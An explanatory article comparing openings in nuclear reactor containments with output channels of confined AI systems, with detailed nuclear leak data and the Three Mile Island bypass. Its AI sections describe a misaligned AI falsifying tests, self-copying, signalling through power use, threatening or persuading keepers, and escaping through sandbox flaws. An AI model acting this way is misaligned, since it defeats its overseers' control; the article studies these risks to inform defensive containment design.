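# Openings in reactor containments and in confined AI systems: usefulness against leakage

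## Why a sealed container needs openings

A reactor containment is the leak-tight building or vessel around a nuclear reactor that holds radioactive material in after an accident. In computing, confinement means running a program so that it can affect or inform the outside only through permitted channels. Engineers have put containments around power reactors since the 1950s. More recently, researchers have proposed confining artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose behaviour nobody can yet guarantee, so that people can test and use them at less risk. Both enclosures need openings, because a reactor behind an unbroken wall could not deliver electricity, and an AI with no output would be safe but useless. However, an opening that lets the useful thing out may also let out other things.

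### What a containment holds back

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms into intensely radioactive fragments called fission products. These normally stay inside the metal-clad fuel, which sits in a closed circuit of water, the coolant. If the circuit breaks and the fuel overheats, radioactive gas, steam and fine particles spill into the surrounding building, the containment. *Performance of Containment Penetrations Under Severe Accident Loadings*, a paper by Parks and Clauss from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes the containment as the last engineered barrier to a release. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety guide on containment design, it also shields people from direct radiation and protects the reactor from outside events such as storms.

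The wall has to withstand pressure as well as keep air in, because hot water escaping from a broken circuit turns to steam at once. *The Role of Large-Scale Containment Model Tests in Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Hessheimer, 2005) gives typical design pressures of 45 to 60 pounds per square inch (three to four atmospheres) above the outside air pressure, and design temperatures above 300°F (about 150°C). Builders make the wall of steel or reinforced concrete.

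"Leak-tight" is a relative term here, since nobody expects leakage to be zero. US regulators ask for an "essentially leak-tight barrier", and the IAEA characterises leaktightness by maximum leak rates, one for the containment as a whole and others for its individual openings. The leak rate is the share of the contained air that escapes in a day.

### What has to cross the wall

A penetration is an opening through the containment wall, together with its seals. The most obvious penetrations carry steam out to the turbine and bring feedwater, the water for boiling, back in. In a boiling water reactor the steam comes straight from the core, so fluid that has touched the fuel routinely leaves the containment. For this type of reactor, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, the part of the US federal code that covers reactor licences, therefore counts the steam and feedwater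 pipes as part of the coolant system as far as the outermost isolation valve, the last valve that can close the pipe where it crosses the wall. A pressurised water reactor, the other common type, makes its steam in a separate water circuit, but that steam must also leave the containment to reach the turbine.

A containment still needs openings after the reactor shuts down, because fission products keep giving off heat, known as decay heat, long after the chain reaction stops. The US General Design Criteria, which date from 1971, therefore require systems that remove this heat, flood the core with emergency cooling water and lower the pressure inside the containment after a loss of coolant. Much of that equipment stands outside the wall and needs pipes through it. A containment without pipes would be a worse barrier, since the trapped heat would keep raising the pressure on it.

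The wall also needs openings for cables, which power the pumps and valves inside and carry instrument readings out to the operators. According to Parks and Clauss, each reactor has 30 to 70 electrical penetration assemblies, the sealed fittings that take cables through the wall. In one design the IAEA describes, metal studs run through a glass disc and carry the current between cables attached on either side. People go in and out through airlocks, and heavy machinery goes through an equipment hatch, a large hole with a bolted cover.

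Containments also tend to leak or break at their openings, sometimes for ordinary reasons. *Nuclear Plant Containment Failure*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a reactor start-up at which a test showed nitrogen leaking from the containment at ten times the permitted rate. The next day workers found three loose bolts on the equipment hatch. Sandia's engineers found similar weak points when they pressurized scale models to failure. Hessheimer reports that a steel model burst at nearly five times its design pressure, with the failure starting among the stiffeners around the equipment hatch. A concrete model began to leak at 2.5 times its design pressure, through a tear in its steel lining near the hatch, but did not rupture until 3.6 times.

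Sandia built these models to check methods of calculation, not to find the strength of real containments. Not every penetration leaks. Parks and Clauss report that three designs of electrical assembly went through ten days of simulated severe accident without detectable leakage, though they warn against assuming the same of other designs. Leakage depends heavily on design, and Bump, Seidensticker and colleagues (1984), in *Characterization of Nuclear Reactor Containment Penetrations*, found virtually no standardisation across the 22 plants they surveyed.

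### Confining an AI

AI researchers also use the terms "boxing" and "containment", and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses both interchangeably with "confinement". "Confinement" is the older term in computer security, dating from Butler Lampson's "confinement problem" of 1973, and it avoids confusion with the reactor building.

Babcock and colleagues were writing about artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at most cognitive tasks. They worried that such a system, if its goals were wrong, would have reasons to falsify its developers' tests, copy itself to other computers and gather resources. Barriers would let developers test it anyway. Babcock and colleagues proposed them as a temporary measure, for use while nobody knows whether the system is safe. Most of the barriers are familiar from computer security,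 such as the sandbox, which is software that blocks a program's access to the rest of the machine.

An output channel is any route by which what an AI produces reaches people, software or machines outside its enclosure. Examples include a reply in a chat window, a file that another program opens, and a command that an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools) sends to a server. A covert channel is a route that carries information although nobody meant it for communication. Babcock and colleagues give the example of an AI that varies its computation so that the graph of its power use carries a message. A screen is a human or automatic check that decides whether an output is released. An engineer who reads AI-written code before it goes into a product is acting as a screen.

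Babcock and colleagues classify enclosures as light, medium or heavy according to the burden they place on the people doing the work, and expect developers in a competitive race to refuse the heavy ones. They also fear that if a system is convenient only up to a point, some researcher will break a security-critical part to get around a limitation. An enclosure with too few openings may therefore end up with unplanned ones. They offer no experiment to support this prediction, but it is plausible, since people also prop open fire doors for convenience.

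### Limiting, isolating, inspecting

Engineers can do three things about an opening they cannot do without: limit it, isolate it, or inspect what passes through it.

Limiting an opening means letting less through it. A containment airlock has two doors, and an interlock keeps at least one of them shut while the reactor runs, so people can pass a few at a time without ever opening a clear path from inside to outside. The AI example in Babcock and colleagues is a system that may answer only a small number of yes/no questions, with the answers securely shuffled before anyone sees them, which leaves no room for a persuasive message.

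Isolating an opening means shutting it off. Where a pipe connects directly to the reactor coolant or to the air in the containment, the IAEA recommends two valves in series, one on each side of the containment wall. An AI's operators can block its network connection with a firewall or leave the computer physically unconnected (an air gap). However, Babcock and colleagues observe that an air gap does not protect the integrity of the tests going on inside.

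Inspection checks what passes through an opening without closing it. The General Design Criteria require nuclear plants to monitor their gas and liquid discharge paths for radioactivity. In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) suggest scanning the inputs and outputs of large language models with several dissimilar filters, so that one may catch a data theft that another has missed. Filtering text is harder than monitoring radiation because a text filter has to assess what the text would do, whereas a radiation monitor measures a physical quantity.

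In both fields, the opening that makes the enclosure useful is also the most likely place for it to leak. A steam line carries out the energy a power station exists to produce, but it is also a large pipe leading out of a building meant to keep everything in. Likewise, a channel that can carry useful computer code can also carry harmful code. Narrowing the opening reduces both the benefit and the danger, so designers argue about how much to let through and under what checks. For reactors, the hatch with loose bolts and the burst models support the claim that openings are the most likely leaks. The claim is less certain for AI, because the wall is also software. Babcock and colleagues found that critical vulnerabilities had been discovered within the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtualisation product (programs that simulate a separate computer), so an AI skilled at hacking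 might be able to escape without using the intended opening.

### A pipe and a sender

The amount of steam that leaks past a worn valve depends on the pressure, the size of the gap and the time, and the leak is not aimed at the most worn valve. An AI, by contrast, may choose what it sends. Babcock and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable one to do so. It might make its keepers offers or threats, or get a message to an untrained person who does not realise that plugging in a cable matters. A source that selects its messages for their effect is a strategic sender.

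There is good reason to suspect that methods that work for pipes fail when the sender can shape its output to get past barriers. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a release partly by multiplying the failure probabilities of independent barriers, and the result might be meaningless if a sender can suit its output to all the barriers at once. But even a strategic sender can't send more than the channel carries, which may be a single yes or no, and much AI output isn't aimed at getting past anything. Nuclear safety also has some experience of hostile intent, since the IAEA expects the containment to protect against malicious acts as well as accidents, though the saboteur comes from outside and isn't the thing being contained.

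### What AI researchers have taken from nuclear safety

Writers often compare AI to nuclear technology, mostly to its military side. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI and sorted them into four groups. Only one group concerns domestic safety regulation; the others deal with the early years of a new technology, international security, and treaties and institutions. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is hard to detect and changes fast, and that private companies develop much of it. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks they matter less than the critics suppose, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear measure would fail for AI.

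The main idea that writers on AI safety have borrowed from nuclear safety is defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that safety never depends on just one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists the containment building among such layers, alongside emergency cooling pumps and operator training. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the principle to alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It argues that no single technique is dependable enough, but that does not settle whether several techniques would fail separately or all together.

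There is less agreement about numbers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) includes probabilistic risk assessment among the nuclear methods that could be useful for AI. In its simplest form, which Gutfraind and Bier set out, the yearly risk is

$$R = \sum_i f_i c_i$$

where $f_i$ is how often accident $i$ happens in a year and $c_i$ is the harm it does. The sum needs a complete list of accidents and a frequency for each. Gutfraind and Bier consider that impractical for systems built on language models, particularly against adversaries who adapt, and they advise developers to treat increasingly capable models as potential adversaries too. They recommend more than a hundred qualitative strategies from engineering and other fields instead, while allowing that numbers may become more useful as data accumulate.

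*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) is the most explicit about which parts of nuclear safety do not carry over to AI. It keeps the general principles, above all that layers should be independent, and cites the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where a single tsunami disabled both the emergency generators and the backup batteries. But it doubts that many specific nuclear measures suit AI, noting that nuclear defence in depth was developed for a machine that operators can put in a safe state by shutting it down. This contrast with AI is weaker than it sounds, because the Fukushima reactors that melted had already shut down when the tsunami arrived, and decay heat did the damage. An AI also stops producing output when somebody stops the program, although whatever it has already sent stays outside.

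Ee and colleagues' point about software is harder to answer. Hardware fails in ways regular enough for engineers to estimate a rate, but software failures arise from the system as a whole and are hard to estimate this way. Reactors also come in a few well-understood designs, and their accidents tend to follow a standard course from the core melting to radioactive material dispersing, while AI systems and their failures vary much more. Ee and colleagues therefore prefer cybersecurity as the model, where defenders already assume that someone is searching for their weak points.

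## The openings in a reactor containment and how they leak

Engineers have only rough estimates of how often the openings in a containment wall fail. In ordinary service, a valve can stay open or a gasket can wear, and the fault may go unnoticed until the next test. In a severe accident, one worse than the designers planned for, heat can destroy the seals and pressure can stretch the wall until it tears. There are thousands of reports of everyday faults, but severe accidents are rare, so knowledge of the leaks they cause comes mainly from experiments.

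### Pipes and cables

A pipe crosses the wall inside a sleeve, a steel tube fixed into the wall. The pipe and wall move by different amounts, so in steel containments builders usually close the space between them with a bellows, a corrugated steel tube that can flex. Parks and Clauss give diameters of 6 to about 60 inches (15 to 150 centimetres) for these bellows, so a torn one could leave a large hole. Most bellows have two layers of stainless steel, and inspectors check them by pressurising the space between the layers and watching for a pressure drop.

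A containment under pressure swells, which in most cases squeezes the bellows. In 1989, Parks and Clauss thought a bellows was extremely likely to tear once its folds had closed completely, but they knew of no tests under such loads. Sandia National Laboratories later ran some. According to its overview of its containment research (2006), 13 bellows in as-new condition withstood full compression or stretching before they leaked. Engineers corroded six more before testing them. Corrosion in only one of two layers made little difference, but bellows that already leaked from corrosion leaked faster as the load grew.

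The electrical assemblies survived ten days of simulated accident under severe conditions. Sandia's engineers first aged them with heat and radiation, then exposed each to the worst conditions expected in its type of containment, in one case 700°F (370°C) at about nine atmospheres. None leaked, so the engineers could not measure how large a hole a failed assembly would leave. All three designs met standards from the mid-1970s. The result is least informative about the oldest assemblies, because no national code covered those made before 1971 and workers often built them on site.

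### Airlocks

Rubber gaskets seal both doors of a personnel airlock. Sandia commissioned tests on a full-size airlock built for a reactor that was never finished. Its design limits were 60 pounds per square inch (psi) and 340°F (170°C), and it did not leak at 300 psi and 400°F (200°C).

To make the airlock leak, the testers heated its inner door to about 650°F (340°C) for two hours and then raised the pressure. Parks and Clauss report that the inner gaskets began to leak significantly at about 150 psi. Sandia's later overview gives 10 psi, but 150 psi agrees better with separate gasket tests. The outer door was much cooler and did not leak. Parks and Clauss warn that less rigid airlocks might do worse.

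In the gasket tests, engineers held the pressure steady and raised the temperature until the gaskets leaked. EPDM, a synthetic rubber, lasted to between 577 and 669°F (303 and 354°C). Silicone began to leak at 512°F (267°C) on average in steam, but held beyond 700°F (371°C) in nitrogen. A severe accident fills the containment with steam, so testing only in dry gas would have greatly overstated the temperature silicone can withstand. Ageing the gaskets before the tests did not change the temperature at which they failed. These tests left a fixed gap between the metal faces. When the faces touched, there was usually no leak even at 700°F.

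About a tenth of US containments seal their airlock doors with inflatable tubes. A deflated tube leaves a gap of 3/8 inch (1 centimetre) around the door. On a small door, the gap has an area of about 90 square inches (580 square centimetres), roughly that of a sheet of letter paper.

Most of Sandia's tests on these tubes wrongly assumed that plants close the air valve once the tube is full, as an expert had told the researchers. With the valve closed, rising containment pressure squeezes the tube and raises the pressure inside it, so a tube inflated to 90 psi did not leak heavily until the containment pressure reached 140 psi. After the tests, the researchers toured a plant and found that the valve stays open. They had also run two tests that held the tube pressure constant, as an open valve does, and in one of these a 90 psi tube leaked heavily at 92 psi. Plants inflate the tubes to at least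 30 psi above the containment's design pressure, so some margin remains, but much less than most of the tests had suggested.

An airlock leaks when both its doors are open, however good their gaskets are. Serkiz (1988), in *Technical Findings and Regulatory Analysis for Generic Safety Issue II.E.4.3*, reviewed fault reports for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One typical fault was that both airlock doors were open at the same time, which an interlock should prevent. The hole is then the size of a doorway, about two square metres even for a small door, though staff usually notice immediately.

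### Equipment hatches

On some equipment hatches, the pressure inside the containment pushes the cover against its seat. On others it pushes the cover off, and only the bolts resist. Builders typically tighten those bolts so that the metal faces begin to part at 1.1 to 1.5 times the design pressure. The compressed gasket then springs back and fills the gap, up to a limit. Beyond that limit, Parks and Clauss calculate the area of the hole as

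$$A = 2\pi r\,(s - s_p)$$

where $r$ is the radius of the hatch, $s$ is how far the faces have moved apart and $s_p$ is how far the gasket can spring back. On a hatch six metres across, for example, one millimetre too much opens about 190 square centimetres, the area of a paperback cover. Ageing matters here, because an old gasket springs back less.

When Sandia tried this method on a model hatch, it predicted the start of the leak reasonably well, but not how fast the leak would grow. The method also needs the force in the bolts, which is usually unknown. Even a record of the torque used to tighten them is not enough to determine it.

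A hatch can also leak because its frame changes shape. As a cylindrical containment swells, it pulls the round sleeve around the hatch into an oval, and the rim of the sleeve slides out from under the seal. Parks and Clauss expect a leak when the sleeve has widened by as much as its own thickness. The steel model that burst at nearly five times its design pressure tore beside the hatch before the seal gave way, although analysts had expected the sleeve's distortion to cause a leak first. Fragments flew more than 1,500 feet (450 metres).

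### Purge and vent lines

Purge and vent lines are ventilation pipes that connect the containment's air with the outside. Valves close them, so they leak if a valve seat wears or somebody leaves a valve open. In 1979 one plant discovered that two 3-inch exhaust bypass valves had been open for about a year and a half. A pipe that wide has a cross-section of about 46 square centimetres, which is smaller than the hole around a deflated door seal, but no accident was needed to open it. Serkiz puts open purge and vent lines in the same class as open airlocks, with leakage of more than a hundred times the permitted rate.

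### Why the wall tears beside an opening

Under pressure a containment wall stretches fairly evenly except where something holds it back. Builders thicken the steel around an opening to make up for the missing wall. The thick part is stiffer and stretches less, so the thinner steel at its edge has to stretch more. In German tests on discs of containment steel, adding a thicker patch in the middle made the discs weaker. Plain discs 2 millimetres thick burst at 4.3 megapascals (about 43 atmospheres), while discs with the patch burst at 2.8 and 3.2 megapascals.

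In a concrete containment, a thin steel liner on the inside of the wall holds in the gas. The concrete carries the load but cracks as it stretches, so gas can escape through it once the liner tears. Sandia National Laboratories identified three things that concentrate strain (stretching relative to length) in the liner: a change in its thickness, the studs that anchor it to the concrete, and a crack in the concrete behind it. All three can occur together at the edge of an opening, and a weld there makes a tear more likely.

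In July 1987, Sandia engineers pumped nitrogen into a one-sixth-scale model of a concrete containment. The model had a design pressure of 46 psi and working copies of hatches and an airlock. After 32 hours, the leak grew from about 10 cubic feet a minute at 140 psi to 50 at 143 psi and 4,000 at 145 psi. At that last rate, the model would lose more than fifty times the gas it held in a day, and the pumps could not keep up.

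Inspectors found tears at several places in the liner, all next to anchor studs near penetrations. Most of the gas had escaped through one tear 22 inches (56 centimetres) long. *Investigation of liner tearing near penetrations in a reinforced concrete containment* reports that this tear ran along the edge of a thickened plate around a cluster of pipes. The other tears probably started at similar pressures, but this one lay along a line of high strain and could keep growing. Before the test, many analysts had expected the studs to break before the liner, and had put little effort into studying the liner.

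### A leak that came early

In September 2000, Sandia tested a later concrete model, a quarter-scale copy of the containment of Ohi-3, a Japanese reactor. The model was made of prestressed concrete, which is squeezed by steel cables called tendons to keep it from cracking. Its leak should have been easier to predict, because analysts knew by then that liners tear. They calculated beforehand that the liner would first tear near the equipment hatch, at 3.2 times the design pressure, but the model began to leak at 2.5 times.

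At twice the design pressure, the model was still essentially leak-tight. At 2.4 times, the acoustic sensor operator reported a change in the sound. At 2.5 times, the model was losing 1.63 percent of its gas a day, although its wall had stretched by an average of only 0.18 percent around the circumference. The engineers kept raising the pressure until it reached 3.3 times the design pressure, when gas escaped faster than they could supply it.

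Dameron, Rashid and Hessheimer (2003), in *Posttest Analysis of a 1:4-Scale Prestressed Concrete Containment Vessel Model*, looked for the reason. The liner had torn in 16 places, all near vertical welds, and almost all of these had flaws in the welding. In many places workers had ground the steel down while repairing welds, typically by about 23 percent of its thickness and in a few spots by 40 percent. The effect of such flaws can be expressed as a concentration factor

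$$K = \frac{\text{strain at the worst point of the liner}}{\text{average strain around the wall}}$$

Dameron and colleagues calculated a $K$ of 45 to 48 for welds without flaws, 59 where grinding had removed 40 percent of the thickness, and 91 where a short piece of the steel strip behind a weld was missing.

The earlier calculations had assumed that the liner would tear at a local strain of 16 percent. With a $K$ of 48, the liner would reach that strain when the wall had stretched by 0.33 percent on average. With a $K$ of 91, 0.18 percent is enough, which is how far the wall had stretched when the leak appeared. The close match may be partly luck, since it isn't certain which tear opened first. Dameron and colleagues also found that a crack in the concrete near the hatch could lower the predicted pressure to 2.8 times the design value, even without bad welds. Still, it is fairly clear that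 the calculations modeled the liner as designed, while the liner that leaked had bad welds. Good welding would only have delayed the leak, because even a flawless liner would have torn by 3.4 times the design pressure.

Analysts were better at predicting when the structure would break than when it would leak, although the purpose of a containment is to prevent leaks. Seventeen organisations made predictions before the test. Their estimates of the breaking pressure varied widely, but those based on the failure of steel parts averaged 3.6 times the design pressure. The model burst at that pressure after engineers resealed it and tested it again.

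These models were also tested at ordinary temperatures, whereas a containment in a severe accident would be hot. Later calculations for the quarter-scale model suggested that heat would only slightly change the pressures at which it leaked and burst, but would make failure at the penetrations more likely.

### The operating record

A leak that develops in ordinary service may already be present when an accident begins. *Reliability analysis of containment isolation systems* (Ames, Pelto and Gallucci, 1985) uses plants' fault reports and leak tests to estimate containment unavailability, the probability that a containment could not do its job at a given moment. Its rough estimates are 0.3 for fairly small leaks that exceed a plant's limits and 0.001 to 0.01 for large leaks.

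These estimates depend heavily on how long each leak lasted. For a fault that is not too common, unavailability is approximately

$$U \approx \lambda \tau$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of leaks per year and $\tau$ is the average duration in years. If a plant springs a leak once every three years, for instance, $U$ is about 0.3 if the leak lasts a year and about 0.03 if it lasts a month. Fewer than a tenth of the reports gave a duration. A leak that turns up in a scheduled test could have started at any time since the previous one, and Serkiz reckons that such leaks had lasted 6 to 12 months on average.

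Serkiz considered the figure of 0.3 far too pessimistic. Plants had to report any leakage above 60 percent of the permitted rate, so some of the supposed failures were within the limit. Staff had immediately noticed 1,258 of the 3,447 faults reported between 1965 and 1983. Only 552 of the other 2,189 were on a direct path from the containment's air to the outside.

Most of those 2,189 faults were in valves. Hatches and airlocks accounted for about 15 percent overall, but for more than 30 percent in pressurised water reactors, whose containments people enter more often. Mechanical problems caused 61 percent of the faults. Serkiz attributes only 6 to 13 percent to human error, depending on how broadly one defines it.

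Using the 552 faults on direct paths, Serkiz made new estimates. The calculation assumes that every leak goes unnoticed for a year, which gives a probability of $1 - e^{-\lambda}$ that a given valve is leaking. It then squares this, because most lines have two valves and both must leak. Squaring is correct only if the valves fail independently. The averages are:

| Leakage, as a multiple of the permitted rate | Boiling water reactors | Pressurised water reactors |
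|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Over 100 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Serkiz's corrected figure for small leaks is lower for boiling water reactors but still about 0.3 for pressurised water reactors. For large leaks, most of the new figures are well above the range Ames and colleagues gave, probably in part because Serkiz assumes each leak lasts a whole year. For very large leaks through an opening with only one barrier, Serkiz's estimates rise to 0.10 and 0.27.

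The estimates also vary widely around their averages. For small leaks in pressurised water reactors, they ranged from 0.006 to 0.90, depending on which year's fault rate Serkiz used. The division by size is partly guesswork, because 1,569 of the 2,189 reports gave too little information to tell how big the leak was. Serkiz assigned these to the three sizes in the same proportions as the rest.

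## Closing the openings in an accident, and the lines that must stay open

While a reactor runs, many of the pipes through its containment wall are open because the plant is using them. When an accident begins, valves have to close most of these pipes within about a minute. Some must stay open because they carry the water that keeps the core from melting. Operators also sometimes open closed lines for good reasons, even when those lines are holding radioactive material in, as they did in the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

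### One valve or two

Criteria 54 to 57 of the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* set the US rules for pipes that cross the wall. Criterion 54 applies to all of them. Operators must be able to detect leaks and shut the pipe off, and they must be able to test its valves. Criteria 55 to 57 then set the number of valves according to what the pipe connects to inside the containment:

| What the pipe connects to | Example | Valves required |
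|---|---|---|
| The reactor's coolant circuit (Criterion 55) | A line that takes coolant out for cleaning | One inside the wall and one outside, each automatic or locked closed |
| The containment's air (Criterion 56) | A purge line | The same |
| Neither (Criterion 57) | Cooling water that flows in and out through a sealed loop | One outside, which may be automatic, locked closed or worked by hand from the control room |

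An automatic valve closes when it receives a signal. A locked-closed valve is one that staff have shut and secured with a mechanical lock or by cutting off its power.

With two valves, the line can still be closed if one fails. Placing them on opposite sides of the wall also helps if the pipe breaks. If it breaks between the wall and the outer valve, for example, the outer valve can't stop the leak, but the inner one can still close the line. The criteria require the outer valve to be as close to the wall as practical, which leaves less pipe where such a break could happen.

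A sealed loop needs only one valve because its pipe is in effect the inner barrier, separating the loop's contents from the reactor. *Containment Isolation System* (2007), an NRC guide for the agency's own reviewers, explains that the valve could stay open without bringing the fluid in the loop into contact with the outside. The NRC accepts the pipe as a barrier only if it can withstand the heat and pressure of an accident, as well as earthquakes and flying debris.

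Designers can depart from the two-valve rule if they justify it. After a pipe break, for instance, pumps may draw spilled water from the bottom of the containment and send it back to the core. A valve inside the wall could then be under water, so the NRC allows both valves to be outside. In that case, a leak-tight housing normally encloses the nearer valve and the pipe between it and the wall.

Under the criteria, a simple check valve cannot serve as the automatic valve outside the wall. A check valve is usually a flap that the flow pushes open and that falls shut when the flow reverses. The criteria give no reason for the exclusion, but the mechanism suggests one. On an outgoing pipe, the flap would stay open for the flow it was supposed to stop. On an incoming pipe, it would close only when something pushed back against it, so gas at low pressure might seep past, and operators could not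 force it shut. Westinghouse's *Systems Standard Design Criteria, Nuclear Steam Supply System, Containment Isolation* (1973), a reactor manufacturer's instructions for meeting the criteria, uses check valves only inside the wall and mainly on incoming pipes, with another kind of valve outside.

### When the power fails

Criteria 55 and 56 require an automatic valve that loses power to move to the position "that provides greater safety". For most pipes that position is closed, so Westinghouse's air-operated valves close if they lose their compressed air or control signal. For a pipe that brings emergency cooling water to the core, the safer position is normally open.

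A valve driven by an electric motor stays in position when it loses power, even if it is open. The NRC accepts this because the other barrier on the same line can still close. That reasoning is weaker in a blackout, which can stop both valves at once, so the NRC also requires plants to be able to close certain valves, and confirm that they are closed, without the normal power supply or the blacked-out reactor's emergency generators.

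Closing both valves can trap water between them. As the containment heats up, this water expands and may burst the pipe. On some lines Westinghouse adds a small bypass around the inner valve, with a check valve that lets the trapped water back into the containment.

### What tells the valves to close

Westinghouse plants isolate the containment in two stages. The first signal comes when emergency cooling water starts to flow into the reactor or when containment pressure becomes high. The second comes only at a higher pressure and closes lines that operators would prefer to keep open longer, such as those carrying cooling water to the main coolant pumps. Both signals override every other automatic control on the valves. If a signal is false, an operator can still open a valve by holding its switch in the open position.

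The valves must also close quickly. The NRC expects most to close in less than a minute, but says that valves on purge lines may need to close in five seconds or less, because these lines lead straight from the containment's air to the outside. These times start when power reaches the valve, so they don't include any delay in the instruments. An open purge line also lets the pressure in the containment fall, which can make emergency cooling less effective, so closing it helps protect the fuel as well as the public.

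Isolation signals must leave some lines open. Essential lines serve systems that the plant needs after an accident, above all the emergency cooling of the core. They may stay open, or open if they were closed. Non-essential lines must close automatically. If an essential line had an automatic valve, a false signal could do great harm by cutting off the cooling water.

Essential lines can instead have valves that operators close by remote control. The operators then need a way to tell when a line is leaking outside the wall, and the NRC suggests measuring flow, temperature and radiation there, or the level of any water that collects. This protection is less certain than automatic closure because it depends on someone reading the instruments correctly during an accident, but the lines are needed to keep the core cool.

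### Three Mile Island Unit 2

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and coolant poured out of the reactor. Emergency cooling water began to flow within minutes, but operators misread their instruments and reduced it. The core began to dry out and a large part of it melted.

The plant's isolation signal depended on the pressure in the containment, not on radiation or the start of emergency cooling. The pressure took nearly four hours to reach the trigger point of about 4 psi (a quarter of an atmosphere), and by then the fuel was already severely damaged.

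Isolation then closed the let-down line, which takes a steady stream of coolant out of the containment for cleaning. The line also helps to fill the tank that supplies clean water to the seals around the main coolant pumps' shafts, and that water has to flow constantly. Operators still needed the pumps to cool what was left of the core, so they bypassed the isolation and reopened the line to protect the seals' water supply.

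The technical staff of the Kemeny Commission, the inquiry that President Carter appointed, traced how the radioactive gases then escaped. Reactor coolant, now full of fission products from the damaged fuel, flowed through the let-down line into the auxiliary building next door. As the pressure dropped, xenon and other gases bubbled out of the coolant there. They entered a vent header, a pipe that collects gas from several tanks, and escaped through leaks in it. The building's ventilation system carried them outside.

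This was a containment bypass, a path by which radioactive material gets outside without entering the containment's air space. The containment worked well, and withstood a hydrogen burn that afternoon that briefly raised the pressure to 28 psi. But a stronger or tighter wall would not have prevented the leak, because a pipe ran from the reactor to leaky equipment on the other side.

The Kemeny Commission estimated that 2.4 to 13 million curies (an old unit of radioactivity) of xenon and similar gases escaped, but only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it left the water easily and passed through the ventilation filters. Most of the iodine stayed dissolved in water or stuck to surfaces, and the filters caught much of the rest.

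The Commission's staff concluded that isolation made little difference to the amounts of xenon and iodine released once the operators had bypassed it. This finding is specific to the accident, in which most of the release came through the let-down system. Isolation was still useful on other lines, where the closed valves helped to keep the containment's air inside. But the finding does show that the number of valves on a line matters little if the plant needs the line open.

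### The rules after the accident

The changes that followed the accident are in a separate set of requirements, which the NRC describes in its review guide. The NRC did not rewrite Criteria 55 to 57, whose wording in 2026 is the same as in Westinghouse's 1973 standard.

Plants must now base isolation on several different kinds of measurement, such as conditions in the reactor's coolant and in the containment, so that an accident that barely affects one will show up in another. The pressure that triggers isolation of non-essential lines must be as low as normal operation allows. A lower setting closes the valves earlier, but a setting within the range of ordinary pressure changes would keep shutting lines needlessly. Purge lines and other direct paths to the outside must also have radiation monitors that can close them, though the NRC does not count these monitors towards the required variety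 of signals.

Plants also had to review every system that crosses the wall and decide whether it was essential. Before the accident, a designer might have left a line open because it was convenient, or closed one that operators would soon want to reopen. The review means that someone has to consider these choices in advance, but it cannot remove the conflict entirely. For example, the let-down line was not part of the emergency cooling system, but the pumps that operators wanted to run depended on it indirectly.

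The NRC now also requires valves to stay closed when operators reset the isolation signal, as they do once its cause has passed. In some control systems, resetting the signal allowed valves to return to their earlier positions, so one action could reopen many lines. Operators must now reopen them deliberately, one valve or one line at a time. The NRC does not accept a written instruction to close all the valves by hand before resetting, presumably because someone in a hurry could forget it. Westinghouse had already designed its valves to stay closed on reset in 1973, before the NRC required it.

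These changes would probably not have prevented most of the release at Three Mile Island. Earlier isolation would have closed the let-down line before the fuel failed, but operators would have had the same reason to reopen it. They reopened it intentionally, and the rule about resetting prevents only accidental reopening. The NRC addressed the cause more directly when it told plants to find and reduce leaks in equipment outside the containment that might carry highly radioactive fluid after an accident. Operators may have to open the line, and tight pipes and tanks at the other end then help limit the release.

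### Plants that switched isolation off

Operators also overrode isolation during ordinary operation. The NRC's *Task II.E.4*, a record of how the agency dealt with containment problems after Three Mile Island, describes two cases from the 1970s. At Millstone-2 in Connecticut, staff purged the containment while the isolation signals to both the inner and outer valves were overridden, so neither would have closed automatically in an accident. At Salem-1 in New Jersey, staff sometimes vented the containment after overriding the signal from a radiation monitor.

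These cases resemble the shortcuts that Babcock and colleagues feared AI researchers would take. The plants had practical reasons to keep their purge lines open. The NRC assumed that 17 of the 72 US plants operating at the time of its estimate purged their containments continuously. About seven of these needed to do so to control temperature or pressure. The other ten had no filters for the air inside, so they replaced the air to reduce the radiation dose to workers.

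The NRC asked plants in 1978 to limit purging. It then learned from at least three manufacturers that their purge valves might not close against the rising pressure of a major pipe break. Plants with such valves had to keep them closed or fit a device that kept them from opening fully, until the plants could show that full opening was safe. Under the 2007 guide, purge valves that do not meet the NRC's standards must stay sealed during operation, and staff must check them at least every 31 days.

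The NRC also considered stricter limits on purging with valves that did meet the standards. It measured the benefit in man-rem, the radiation dose added up over everyone exposed. A complete ban during operation would have prevented about 46 man-rem over the remaining lives of all 17 plants, roughly what 150 Americans receive from natural background radiation in a year. The figure is low because people would be harmed only if a pipe broke during purging and the valves then failed. Such an estimate is much less reassuring if staff have switched the signals off.

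The NRC found that raising a containment's leak rate up to tenfold would add very little to the total risk from design accidents, the ones plants are built to withstand, and it imposed no new requirement for continuous leak checks. This result does not cover severe accidents, which the agency studied separately. For design accidents, it suggests that engineers should worry more about large lines left open than about slightly worn seals.

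### Opening the containment to save it

A containment can also fail because all its openings are closed. If the cooling systems stop working, decay heat keeps turning water into steam, and the pressure rises until part of the structure breaks. Operators can prevent this by opening a line to vent some of the gas.

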